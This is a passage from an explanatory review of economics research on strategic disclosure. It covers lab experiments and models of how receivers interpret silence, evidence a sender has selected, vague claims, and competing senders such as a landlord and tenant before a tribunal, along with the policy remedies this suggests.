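Senders also account for some of the missing disclosure. In Montero and Sheth's baseline version, receivers guessed 2.26 on average when the sender stayed silent, so every sender with a 3 or more should have reported. Yet 37% of senders with a 3 hid it, as did 16% with a 4 and 10% with a 5. These senders may have expected receivers to guess higher than they did, or they may not have thought about the receivers.

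Benndorf and colleagues studied senders alone by replacing the receivers with a formula. Six players acted as workers with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Workers who revealed their productivity received it as their wage, minus a fee, while those who hid it received the average productivity of everyone who hid. This meant that no naive employer could make hiding profitable by overpaying silent workers.

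Suppose the fee is 100. If nobody reveals, every worker is paid 483, and only the best worker gains by revealing, since she keeps 607 − 100 = 507. Once she reveals, the average among the others falls to 458, so the second-best worker also gains by revealing, because she keeps 482 after the fee. This continues until only the worker with 200 is hiding. The fifth worker should reveal only if she expects all four workers above her to do so, which takes five steps of reasoning. In an earlier experiment with the same numbers, 82% of people took at least one step, 45% took at least three, and only 7% took five.

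With a fee of 28, the three best workers gain by revealing no matter what the others do, and two steps of reasoning are enough for everyone else. Benndorf and his co-authors tested each fee with two ways of deciding. In some groups, workers chose without seeing the others' choices. In other groups, they watched everyone's current choice on the screen for five minutes and could change their own at any time, so they didn't have to predict what the others would do.

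| Share of the five best workers who revealed | Fee of 100 | Fee of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Others' choices hidden | 55% | 78% |
| Others' choices visible | 67% | 95% |

Workers with a productivity of 448 needed the longest chain of reasoning to conclude that they should reveal it. When the fee was high and choices were hidden, none of them revealed it, and no group reached full disclosure. When the fee was low and choices were visible, 91% of them revealed it, and 73% of groups reached full disclosure.

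Lowering the fee had a clearer effect than making choices visible, which had only a weakly significant effect overall and no significant effect when the fee was high. This also fits the explanation. If one careless worker near the top fails to reveal, those below her have no reason to reveal when the fee is 100, even if they can see her choice, but others still gain by revealing when the fee is 28.

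Groups that could see each other's choices also disclosed in roughly the order the theory describes. With the high fee, exactly one worker always stood to gain by switching to disclosure, and that worker was the most likely to change her choice next. Unraveling, which in the original theory happens only in people's reasoning, can thus happen through their actual choices when they can observe each other.

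This experiment can't show how many steps people take when they interpret silence, because its receivers were a formula. Hagenbach and Saucet counted the steps for receivers, using a method from Li and Schipper and from Hagenbach and Perez. The receiver first realizes that the message must be true. She then sees that a sender with a 5 would have reported it, which rules out 5. She can rule out 4 in the same way, and so on down to 2. Ruling out each number takes two steps, one from the sender's point of view and one from her own, so she needs nine steps to get from complete silence to a guess of 1.

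In their neutral games, more than 90% of receivers reached the third step at least once, but fewer than a quarter ever reached the ninth. Receivers who scored better on an intelligence test were more skeptical, and Li and Schipper had found the same link with depth of reasoning. Montero and Sheth found a similar pattern with three questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. A receiver's guess after silence was about 0.08 lower for each question she got right. These differences are small, so selecting higher-scoring receivers would reduce naivety but not eliminate it.

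### Advice and a familiar setting

Two receivers might interpret silence better together than alone. In one version of Montero and Sheth's experiment, each sender faced a pair of receivers who could chat for up to a minute before guessing separately. Another version had no chat, but its instructions described a restaurant owner who could display or withhold a food hygiene rating, with a card that closely resembled the real English sticker. The players were students in a city where they could see such stickers on restaurant doors.

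Neither change had a significant effect on receivers. The average guess after silence was 2.26 in the baseline, 2.23 with the chat and 2.19 with the restaurant. Each version had only six sessions, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But receivers in the restaurant version overestimated hidden ratings by 0.37 on average, slightly more than in the baseline, because restaurant owners hid fewer high ratings.

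Talking didn't help, perhaps because receivers rarely discussed why a sender might hide a number. Only 70 of their 2,302 chat messages (3%) did so. One receiver wrote that the sender would "definitely reveal if its 3, 4, 5", which is the start of the right argument. Pairs that sent more messages of this kind guessed lower. In most of the other messages, receivers greeted each other, chatted about something else or compared the numbers they intended to guess. Without feedback, a receiver who understood the argument also couldn't show her partner that it worked.

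The restaurant setting lowered the average guess that senders expected after silence to 1.89, from 2.29 in the baseline version. Senders seemed to assume that diners would be suspicious of a missing sticker. But the diners were no more suspicious than other receivers, and the owners did not display their ratings significantly more often.

Context may matter more when the information is personal. Benndorf and colleagues found in 2015 that disclosure was about ten percentage points lower when players acted as workers, as in the main version of their game, than when the same game was described differently. Montero and Sheth suggest that people are reluctant to reveal sensitive facts such as their health, even in a role-play, but don't mind revealing a restaurant's rating.

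### When the skeptical conclusion is unwelcome

A receiver may also care what she concludes. Hagenbach and Saucet gave 464 people a 15-question intelligence test, then had them play ten games without feedback. For about half of the receivers, the state was their own rank on the test, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), compared with four randomly chosen earlier test-takers. For the rest, it was a meaningless rank that the computer generated in a similar way. Senders saw only a secret number, so they couldn't tell which kind of rank they were describing.

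In some sessions, senders earned more when the receiver guessed a better rank. If one of these senders says only that the rank is "between 1 and 4", it is probably 4, and a skeptical receiver should guess 4. That conclusion is easy to accept when the rank is meaningless, but less pleasant when it means that three other people did better on an intelligence test.

Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fully skeptical guess. The average score fell from 0.58 for meaningless ranks to 0.47 for intelligence ranks, and the share of receivers who ever took at least seven steps of reasoning fell from 54% to 19%. More optimistic guesses raised receivers' average loss relative to the skeptical guess from €1.19 to €1.35 per game.

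In other sessions, senders earned more when the receiver guessed a worse rank, so a skeptical receiver would draw a flattering conclusion from silence. In these sessions, receivers were about as skeptical about intelligence ranks as about meaningless ones. So they could reason about their own intelligence, but did so less thoroughly when the answer was likely to hurt.

Receivers may have been honestly judging their own performance rather than deceiving themselves. A receiver who found the test easy has a reason to doubt that she came last. Consistent with this, receivers who thought they had done well were less skeptical when skepticism implied a bad rank, and more skeptical when it implied a good one. Hagenbach and Saucet concede that they can't easily separate the wish to be clever from an honest belief that one is. But the pattern was no stronger among people who were more certain of their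 self-assessment, which is some evidence against the honest-belief explanation.

If people do avoid unwelcome conclusions, receivers are likely to be least skeptical of silence when they care about the answer. Hagenbach and Saucet give the example of shoppers who like to think that what they buy is good for the environment. These shoppers may be less skeptical about a missing green label than about a missing label on something they don't care about.

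### When receivers do adapt

In *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) varied how much buyers knew about the pool of evidence available to the seller. Buyers adjusted quite well and, if anything, became more skeptical. Koch and his co-authors conclude that naivety may be less common when something about the situation prompts buyers to look more closely.

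Montero and Sheth's restaurant labels changed only how the game was described, whereas uncertainty about the seller's evidence changes the buyer's problem. A buyer who doesn't know how much evidence there is may be more likely to wonder what she hasn't seen. In the five-state game, a blank screen doesn't prompt her to wonder about this, even though she knows exactly what is missing. But sellers in the 2025 experiment could choose which true facts to show, so its buyers were judging selected evidence rather than plain silence.

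## Selected and vague evidence

Selection means showing the most favorable items from a larger pool of true evidence. The receiver can tell when a sender is silent, but when a sender selects, she sees genuine evidence and has to consider what pool it came from to interpret it.

Suppose a seller has run ten tests on a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each test comes out favorable with probability 0.7 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The buyer will look at only three results, so the evidence limit is three. The seller shows three favorable results whenever it has them.

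A naive buyer treats these as three ordinary tests. A favorable result is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely for a good product as for a bad one, so three of them give odds of (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. She concludes that the product is good with 93% probability.

But a seller with three favorable results out of ten shows her the same thing as a seller with ten out of ten, so she has learned only that at least three tests were favorable. The chance of that is 0.998 for a good product and 0.617 for a bad one, so the correct odds that the product is good are about 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 62%.

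She would be even more mistaken if the seller showed two favorable results and one unfavorable one. At face value, the odds are still 2.3 to 1 that the product is good. But the seller would have shown a third favorable result if there had been one, so the other seven tests must have been unfavorable too, and the actual odds are 161 to 1 that the product is bad.

The meaning of three favorable results depends heavily on how many tests the seller ran:

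| Tests run | Correct odds that the product is good | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 5 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |

Unraveling doesn't solve this problem, because a seller with ten favorable results can't set itself apart from a seller with three when the buyer looks at only three. In the five-state game, the best of the silent senders could always set itself apart by disclosing. Here, if the buyer looked at all the results she was shown, the seller would show every favorable one, and she would count the missing ones as failures and learn how all ten tests came out. With the limit, even a sophisticated buyer loses information, although her estimates are right on average.

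To judge selected results, the buyer also has to know how many tests the seller ran, whereas to be skeptical of silence she only needs to know that the seller had evidence. If she assumes the worst, that the seller ran hundreds of tests, she will ignore the results altogether, which would be unfair to a seller who ran only three.

### Choosing balls from an urn

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, varied both the pool and the evidence limit in a laboratory. The state was the color of an urn, which was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each urn held balls marked with letters, and the better letters were more common in the red one:

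| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the urn's color and N balls drawn from it at random, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, whatever the urn's color, and receivers did better when it was accurate. Both sides knew N and K, so if a receiver misread the balls, the reason wasn't a mistaken belief about how many had been drawn.

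The limit K was 1 or 3, and the pool size N was K, 10 or 50, giving six versions. When N equals K, senders can hide balls but cannot choose from a larger pool, so these versions isolate concealment. Each of 414 students at Columbia and New York University played one version for 30 rounds, with fixed roles, changing partners and full feedback after every round. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

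Farina and colleagues focus on the equilibrium in which senders show their K best balls. The game has other equilibria, but this is the only one in which a better-looking message always leads to a higher guess. If a sender has only one ball and it is an A, the urn is red with 82% probability. If the A is the best of ten balls, the probability is about 60%, because 65% of senders with a yellow urn also have an A to show. If it is the best of fifty, the probability is about 50%, because almost every sender has an A.

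Farina and colleagues measured concealment by the number of balls senders showed as a share of the limit. To measure selection, they gave each message a grade point average, with 4 points for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C and 1 for a D or a hidden ball. Balls shown at random would average 2.5.

| Limit and pool | Balls shown, as share of limit | Average grade | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
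| 1 of 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 |

Without a larger pool to choose from, senders hid about a third of the balls. Hiding a D was harmless, since a receiver who assumes the worst treats a hidden ball as a D anyway, but senders also hid better balls. With a pool of ten or fifty, they had something good to show and almost stopped hiding balls, so a regulator who checked only whether they had filled their quota would have found nearly perfect compliance.

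### When selection helps, and senders who wouldn't mislead

Selection can make evidence more informative. A receiver learns more about the urn from the best three balls out of ten than from three balls out of three, because a sender with a red urn has three As to show 90% of the time and a sender with a yellow urn only 7% of the time. With fifty balls, the sender with a yellow urn has three As 89% of the time, so the best three are no longer more informative than three out of three.

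Farina and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the color of the urn and a receiver's guess, where 1 means the guess is always right. They calculated this correlation for an ideal receiver who knew how senders behaved and for the real receivers.

| Limit and pool | Predicted | Available in senders' messages | Absorbed by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
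| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With a pool of fifty, senders' messages contained much more information than the theory predicts. To find out why, Farina and colleagues grouped senders by how their grades differed from the prediction for each color of urn. With a limit of three and a pool of fifty, 71% behaved roughly as predicted. Another 17% showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, when they often showed their worst. No sender could lie, but these senders also avoided using true evidence to create a false impression, so Farina and colleagues call them deception averse.

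Deception-averse senders averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who selected as predicted, so their scruples cost them about 17 cents a round. When the pool was ten, they made up 9% of senders and earned 32 points, compared with 60 for those who selected as predicted.

Earlier disclosure experiments had little chance of finding such people, because theory predicts full disclosure in those games and a sender can't reveal more than everything. Each version of this experiment had only about 35 senders, so 17% is six people and 9% is three. Similar senders appeared in all six versions, so they are unlikely to be a fluke, but the experiment can't show how common they are or whether they would behave the same way if selling were their job.

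### How receivers read the selected balls

Receivers understood that a larger pool makes good evidence less impressive. When the limit was one, their average guess after seeing an A fell from 82% with a pool of one ball to 64% with a pool of fifty. Farina and colleagues calculated how much receivers should have lowered their guesses for messages with the same grade as the pool grew, given what senders actually did. Receivers made about two-thirds of that adjustment in three of the four comparisons and four-fifths in the other.

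Receivers therefore guessed too high, and by similar amounts whether senders showed nothing or chose which balls to show. After complete silence, they overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 percentage points when the limit was one ball and by 15 when it was three, though the second figure comes from only 39 messages. When senders showed as many balls as the limit allowed from a larger pool, the overestimate was between 5 and 12 points. Receivers also guessed 5 points too high when they saw the only ball there was, so part of each overestimate is probably due to general optimism and not a failure to think about the sender.

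Selection distorted guesses more than silence did overall because it was much more common. In the version with a single ball, receivers encountered silence about a third of the time, so their mistakes about it added about 3 points to the average error. In the versions with one ball out of ten or fifty, nearly every message was selected, and the average error was 10 to 12 points.

The pattern is less clear with a limit of three. The average error was about 5 points with a pool of three or ten and rose to 12 with a pool of fifty. An increase at ten appears only after adjusting for the grades of the messages. Still, no version with a larger pool had a clearly smaller error than its counterpart without a larger pool.

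Naivety about silence and neglect of selection may be the same habit of taking evidence at face value. If a fixed share of receivers has this habit, those receivers will learn nothing from hidden balls and too much from selected ones. Farina and colleagues show that such a model produces errors that vary across the six versions much as the real errors did.

### Products with several attributes

Receivers might notice an omission more easily when the sender discloses something related. If a company sells in Boston and New York but reports only its New York results, receivers will probably wonder how Boston is doing.

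In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) tested this idea with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played the five-state game. The other half played a version in which the sender saw two independent numbers from 1 to 5 and could reveal one, both or neither. Receivers guessed each number separately. Everyone played 50 rounds in a fixed role without feedback, and in the last 20 they also stated their beliefs for a reward.

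Senders here could reveal all their numbers, so in theory a sender who reveals only one must be hiding a 1. In practice, senders revealed just one number in 37% of rounds, and about half of the numbers they hid in those rounds were above 1.

Senders did reveal low numbers more often when they had two numbers instead of one. The share of 2s they revealed rose from 29% to 51%, and the share of 1s and 2s together rose from 16.5% to 33.4%, while the rates for higher numbers hardly changed. The senders' stated beliefs explain the increase, since they expected an average guess of 1.97 if they revealed nothing, but only 1.75 for the hidden number if they revealed the other one.

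Receivers didn't react as senders expected. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.25 in the game with one number and 2.58 in the game with two, while the true averages were about 1.8 and 1.9. They were no more suspicious when they saw one number beside a blank space than when they saw two blank spaces. Their stated beliefs followed the same pattern, and they often thought the hidden number might be higher than the revealed one.

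So senders with a 2 were too cautious. Revealing it led to an average guess of about 2.15, and hiding it would have led to a higher one. Receivers benefited because senders expected skepticism that receivers didn't have. With feedback, senders might have discovered this and gone back to hiding their 2s.

This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Koch and co-authors, in which buyers became more skeptical when they were unsure how much evidence the seller had. Perhaps people treat a blank space next to a number as a separate, smaller problem, but neither experiment tested this.

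### Vague statements

Senders can also choose among many true statements about a single fact. A wine whose label says only "France" probably doesn't come from Bordeaux, because the producer would have mentioned it.

Deversi and colleagues had 158 people in Munich play 15 rounds of a game with states from 0 to 5. In the flexible version, senders could name any unbroken range that contained the state. In the precise version, they could report the exact number or stay silent. Players received feedback after each round.

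In theory, senders who can be vague name a range from the true state up to 5. If a sender with a 2 says "2 to 5", a sophisticated receiver guesses 2 and a naive one guesses the midpoint, 3.5. If any report must be exact and half of receivers are naive, senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent. Naive receivers then guess 2.5, and sophisticated ones guess 0.5.

Banning vagueness therefore makes sophisticated receivers less accurate. They can decode every range perfectly when ranges are allowed, but under the ban they can't tell a 0 from a 1 after silence, so their average error rises from 0 to 0.17. Naive receivers gain much more than sophisticated ones lose, with their average error falling from 1.25 to 0.67. Deversi and colleagues prove that precise language makes receivers as a group more accurate whatever the share of naive ones, at least when all states are equally likely.

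Most senders in the experiment worked out how to be vague. For every state except 1, the most common message was the one the theory predicts, and senders in state 1 usually said nothing. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its midpoint. By one classification, 57% of receivers were sophisticated, meaning they hardly ever gave the fully naive guess.

Senders disclosed something 75% of the time in the flexible version and 51.5% of the time in the precise one. Senders who followed the best available strategy did well by being vague, with an average guess of 3.40 compared with 2.87 for precise disclosure.

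The evidence that precision helps naive receivers is fairly strong. In the 2018 version of their study, Deversi and colleagues estimated that naive receivers' guesses were about 0.25 closer to the truth in the precise version of the game. The evidence is weaker for receivers as a whole, whose improvement of 0.06 was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.16 and significant in the 70% of rounds in which senders behaved as predicted, but the researchers chose that restriction after seeing the data. They attribute the gap between the two estimates largely to 12 rounds in which a sender with a 5 inexplicably stayed silent, 11 of them in the precise version. Experienced companies are unlikely to make that mistake, so 0.16 may be the better guide to a real market.

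Some institutions already limit vagueness without forcing anyone to disclose. Stiftung Warentest, a German organization that tests consumer products, lets companies advertise a verbal rating such as "very good" only if they also give the exact mark. In the United States, criminal defendants may refuse to testify, but most courts hold that those who choose to testify can be questioned on every issue relevant to the trial.

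### Senders with less obvious motives

In all these experiments, the receiver knew that the sender wanted a high guess. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet varied the sender's motives. The sender held two cards, each yellow or blue, and could show both, one or neither. The receiver earned 3 points for identifying the hand as two yellow cards, two blue cards or one of each, and nothing otherwise. Across 21 sessions, 354 people, mostly science students in France, played 3,690 rounds with feedback.

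The sender's payoffs varied by session. In some sessions, they created a cycle of senders who each wanted to pass for the next. For instance, a sender with two yellow cards wanted to pass for one with two blue cards, and vice versa. Other sessions had no such cycle.

Senders who wanted the truth known showed both cards almost every time. Senders who wanted to be mistaken for another type showed both only 5% of the time, and otherwise showed no cards somewhat more often than they showed one. Receivers identified 80% of hands correctly without a cycle and 62% with one.

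| Receivers' accuracy | No cycle | Cycle | Guessing among possible hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cards shown | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| One card shown | 76% | 54% | 50% |
| No card shown | 58% | 44% | 33% |

When the arrows formed no cycle, receivers chose the skeptical interpretation 90% of the time after seeing one card and 73% of the time after silence. Partial evidence seems to have helped them, unlike in the experiment by Farina and Leccese. However, this task was easier. One card leaves only two possible hands, so a random guess would match the skeptical interpretation about half the time. These players also learned the answer after every round.

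The most instructive game had a cycle but also a fully disclosing equilibrium. Senders with two cards of the same color wanted the receiver to think they had two of the other color, while senders with a mixed hand wanted the receiver to know the truth. Full disclosure requires the receiver to take silence as a sign of a mixed hand, because then the other senders gain nothing by staying silent. Receivers did this in only 8% of their choices after silence.

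The other receivers should not be called naive. Senders with a mixed hand had no reason to be silent, so these receivers sensibly attributed silence to senders who did have a reason. The "skeptical" reading would have deterred silence if everyone had expected it, but it was usually wrong about the actual senders. A low rate of skepticism therefore indicates naivety only when silence really is bad news.

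### Which error is larger, and which is harder to correct

Ignoring selection misleads a receiver more than ignoring silence does when the sender has plenty of evidence and the receiver will look at little of it. Suppose the seller in the first example has run only one test and hides an unfavorable result. The product then has a 30% chance of being good if the seller is silent, which happens half the time. A naive buyer who stays at 50% is 20 points too high. If the seller has run ten tests and can show only three, she is 31 points too high when she sees three favorable results, which happens 81% of the time.

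The urn experiment supports the second half of this comparison better than the first. Receivers made about equally large mistakes per message whether senders stayed silent or selected their evidence, but selection did more harm overall because receivers encountered it constantly. Real buyers may do worse than these students, who knew exactly how many balls the sender had.

Selection is also harder to correct than nondisclosure. A law can require every restaurant to display its rating, and an inspector can easily check whether it does. If a law required senders to show three balls, those choosing from a pool of fifty would show three As, as most already do. To prove selection, a regulator would have to audit how the sender chose the evidence or find a bias across many disclosures.

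Experience may not help much either. Feedback almost eliminated the error about silence in the five-state game, where receivers saw the right answer every round. Receivers in the urn game also got feedback every round, but they kept overestimating both silent and selective senders. A receiver who guesses 64% and then sees a red urn can't tell from that round that her guess was too high.

Raising the evidence limit is one of several remedies for selection that Farina and colleagues consider. In theory this always helps. In the ten-test example, the odds after an all-favorable report rise from 1.6 to 1 with three results to 6.3 to 1 with five and 61 to 1 with seven. But receivers have to process the extra evidence. With a pool of fifty balls, raising the limit from one to three lowered the correlation between their guesses and the truth from 0.23 to 0.15, although the change was not statistically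 significant.

Another remedy is to specify which items the sender must show. If the buyer picks three tests before the seller knows the results, three favorable results really are worth 12.7 to 1, and a naive buyer reads them correctly. But a smaller pool can carry less information, as it did when senders had three balls instead of ten.

A rule could also require the seller to summarize the whole pool of tests, as nutrition labels do for food. "Seven of ten tests favorable" is short and gives the buyer odds of about 30 to 1. She no longer has to think about the seller's motives, but somebody has to check that there were only ten tests.

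## When opposed senders can replace a skeptical receiver

A buyer who misreads silence or selected evidence may not need to become more skeptical if somebody else has a reason to show her what the seller left out. Courts rely on this idea when they let each side present its own case. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant facts. They reached three conclusions about a decision-maker who gets verifiable information from interested parties:

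- If she is sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want, she may not need competition.
- If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for skepticism and prior knowledge.

The first conclusion reflects the unraveling argument, which needs only one sender. The five-state game illustrates the second. If every sender wants a high guess, they all hide the state when it is 1 or 2, and a naive receiver then guesses 3, no matter how many senders there are.

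### Two opposed senders and a naive receiver

Suppose a tribunal sets the rent of a flat according to its condition, which is the state in the five-state game. The landlord wants the tribunal to guess high, and the tenant wants it to guess low. Both have a surveyor's report that states the true condition, and either can show it for free. The tribunal is naive and guesses 3 if nobody shows the report.

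| True condition | Guess if both are silent | Who gains by showing the report | Final guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Tenant | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Tenant | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Landlord | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | Landlord | 5 |

The tribunal always guesses correctly, although it never draws any conclusion from silence. If it heard only the landlord, who would hide the 1s and 2s, its average squared error would be 1. The error would be the same if it heard only the tenant, who would hide the 4s and 5s.

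To prove this in general, suppose that in some state the receiver decides differently than she would with full information. If at least one sender prefers the fully informed decision and can prove the state, that sender will prove it, so the mistake cannot occur in equilibrium. When two senders' interests are directly opposed, any mistake that helps one hurts the other, so one of them always wants to correct it. The claim that honesty wins in AI debate relies on similar reasoning.

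This argument requires less of the receiver than unraveling does. The tribunal doesn't need to know how common each condition is. If it guessed 2 or 4.9 after silence, the tenant would still reveal any lower number and the landlord any higher one. The tribunal doesn't even need to know which party wants the higher guess. With one sender, that kind of uncertainty made full disclosure impossible.

The parties also need little reasoning. Each only has to compare the true condition with the tribunal's likely guess, whereas the workers in Benndorf and colleagues' study sometimes needed five steps of reasoning to see that they should disclose. An opposing party can also counter vague claims. If a landlord truthfully says that the flat is "a 2, a 4 or a 5", a naive tribunal might guess 3.7 unless the tenant shows that it is a 2.

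The senders' interests can align in some states, as long as in every state at least one sender wants the receiver to choose correctly. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies two senders who lean in opposite directions and a receiver who chooses between two actions. When the facts strongly favor one action, even the sender who leans the other way agrees with it.

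Milgrom and Roberts also mention a decision-maker who wants to advance the parties' welfare. Suppose a manager can send a technician to only one of two offices and wants to save the company as much money as possible. The visit would save the first office £5,000 or the second £3,000. If the manager is about to choose the second, the first office has a reason to prove both figures. More generally, a mistake that lowers the parties' total benefit must hurt at least one of them.

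The senders still have to predict how the receiver will respond to silence. A tenant who expects a guess of 1.9 after silence will not reveal a 2, because he thinks silence is better for him. If the tribunal actually guesses 3, no one corrects its mistake. Senders in the restaurant version of Montero and Sheth's experiment also expected more skepticism than receivers showed. An opponent who makes the same error may fail to inform a naive receiver because he assumes that she is already skeptical.

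### When an opponent lacks the evidence

Suppose the landlord and the tenant each independently have the surveyor's report half the time. If the flat is a 1 and the tenant has no report, the landlord stays silent and the tribunal guesses 3. Across all cases, the tribunal's average squared error is 1, the same as if it heard only from a landlord who always had the report.

Missing evidence also changes what senders show to a sophisticated receiver. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove that if disclosure is free and two opposed senders may each lack the same piece of evidence, each discloses strictly less than he would alone. In the continuous game where half of senders have no evidence, a lone sender who wants a high guess hides the lowest 41% of states. If he faces an opponent who also has the evidence half the time, he hides the lowest 50%. Because the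 opponent may be hiding a high state, the receiver's guess after silence rises from 0.41 to 0.5, which gives the first sender less reason to disclose.

The receiver still gains from the opponent in this example because he reveals low states when he can, which cuts her average squared error from 0.057 to 0.042. A naive receiver does just as well, since her guess of 1/2 after silence is correct when the two senders hide the same amount. But if the landlord usually has the report and the tenant rarely does, silence again suggests a low state, and a naive tribunal will guess too high.

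### When both sides want to hide the same fact

Opponents may both want to hide the same fact. Suppose the tribunal condemns any flat that it believes is a 1, and the tenant would have to move out. The tenant still wants a low guess, but not a 1, so neither side shows a report of a 1. The tribunal guesses 3 for these flats, and its average squared error is 0.8, compared with 1 if it heard only the landlord. Most of the benefit of hearing both sides is lost, even though the parties disagree about four of the five conditions, because the tribunal makes its largest error on the condition they both hide.

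Giving senders more evidence can even hurt the receiver in such cases. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) discusses a 2013 model by Sourav Bhattacharya and Arijit Mukherjee in which a receiver can do worse when a sender becomes more likely to be informed. In that model, this can happen only if the senders rank some of the possible decisions in the same order.

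### When the proof is too long to show

The surveyor's report fits on one page, but some facts take a lot of evidence to prove. In the earlier example, a seller has run ten tests on a product that may be good or bad and has to show the buyer exactly three results. The seller picks the three most favorable. A rival with the same ten results would show the three least favorable.

Whether seven of the ten tests were favorable or only three, the buyer sees three favorable results from the seller and three unfavorable ones from the rival. Such ties occur 62% of the time, and she can then do no better than toss a coin. With twenty tests, ties would occur 96% of the time.

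The table shows how often a buyer correctly identifies the product as good or bad. A naive buyer judges the product to be good if most of the results she sees are favorable.

| Results the buyer sees | Sophisticated buyer | Naive buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Three from the seller | 69% | 57% |
| Three from the seller and three from the rival | 69% | 69% |
| Six from the seller | 90% | 76% |
| All ten | 90% | 90% |

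The rival fully makes up for the naive buyer's lack of skepticism but does not make the sophisticated buyer more accurate. The results that would break the tie are still missing, and the limit prevents either sender from proving the outcomes of all ten tests.

If the buyer has time to read six results, she does better getting all six from the seller than three from each of two opposed senders, even if she is naive. A seller with a bad product can usually find three favorable results but seldom six. Opposed senders therefore correct the bias in selected evidence more reliably than they restore the information lost through selection.

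### When the receiver misreads the report

Suppose the tribunal thinks 1 is the best condition and 5 the worst, as with marks in German schools. If the flat is a 1, the landlord shows the report and the tribunal guesses 5. The tenant cannot correct this by showing the same report again. If the flat is a 5, the tenant shows the report and the tribunal guesses 1.

The tribunal's average squared error is now 8, compared with 2 if it had seen no evidence. The proof assumed that showing the truth would lead to the right decision. When disclosure leads to the wrong decision, the party who benefits from the error is the one who discloses. The other party can help only if he can also prove how the scale works.

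### When the senders make a deal

The landlord might pay the tenant to keep quiet. If each point on the guess is worth £100 to each of them, no payment can make both better off. When the flat is a 1, the tenant gains £200 by showing the report, and silence is worth exactly £200 to the landlord.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) makes a related point about senders who choose in advance how much information to reveal. Because either sender can reveal everything, and one's gain is the other's loss, each does exactly as well in any equilibrium as under full revelation.

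The landlord and tenant can make a deal when their stakes are unequal. Suppose the landlord owns an identical flat next door, so that each point is worth £200 to him. He would pay up to £400 to hide a 1, and the tenant would accept anything over £200 to stay silent. Both gain if he pays £300, and a similar deal works when the flat is a 2. The landlord still reveals a 4 or a 5, because hiding it is worth less to the tenant than revealing it is worth to him. The tribunal's average squared error returns to 1, the same as without the tenant. The proof works when senders with opposed interests act alone, but it can fail when one can pay the other to stay silent.

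### When showing evidence is expensive

When disclosure is costly, some mistakes go uncorrected. If showing the surveyor's report costs the equivalent of 1.2 points, neither party will show it to move the guess by only 1 point, so the 2s and 4s stay hidden. Adding the tenant still reduces the naive tribunal's average squared error, from 1.2 when it hears only the landlord to 0.4 when it hears both parties.

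However, Kartik and colleagues (2026) show that an opposed sender can leave even a sophisticated receiver worse off when disclosure is costly. Their senders have separate pieces of evidence about a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. In one example, each sender has evidence 80% of the time. Each piece of evidence, taken alone, would justify a probability of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 that the claim is true, and showing it costs the sender 0.36 on the same scale.

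Suppose the only sender wants the receiver's belief to be high and has evidence worth 0.7. If he shows it, he gets 0.7 minus the cost of disclosure, or 0.34. If he stays silent, the receiver's belief drops to about 0.31, so the sender discloses.

Now suppose an opponent discloses only conclusive evidence that the claim is false. When the opponent shows nothing, the receiver's belief rises. The first sender thinks the claim is probably true, so he expects this to happen more often than the receiver does. He estimates that if he stays silent, her belief will now average about 0.341. That is slightly more than 0.34, so he withholds his evidence.

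In the resulting equilibrium, each sender shows only conclusive evidence. The receiver's average squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.1864 in her best equilibrium with one sender and 0.25 with no evidence. The harm is small and requires a high cost, so the example shows that an extra sender can hurt the receiver but gives less reason to think that one usually does. Oddly, if the cost rises to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver does as well as she did with one sender.

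When neither disclosing nor concealing evidence is costly, adding a second sender with separate evidence doesn't change what the first one shows, and the receiver benefits from having both. When concealment is costly, each sender discloses more if the other does, so the receiver gains from the second sender's evidence and from fuller disclosure by the first. As an example of a concealment cost, Kartik and his co-authors cite the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. A tribunal that wants its two sides to bring out the facts therefore has reason to make evidence easy to present and to punish those who hide it.

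These results assume that the senders have independent evidence. When both senders have the same evidence and disclosure is costly, the receiver can sometimes gain by barring one of them, according to a 2019 paper by Winand Emons and Claude Fluet that Kartik and colleagues cite.

### Experiments with rival sellers

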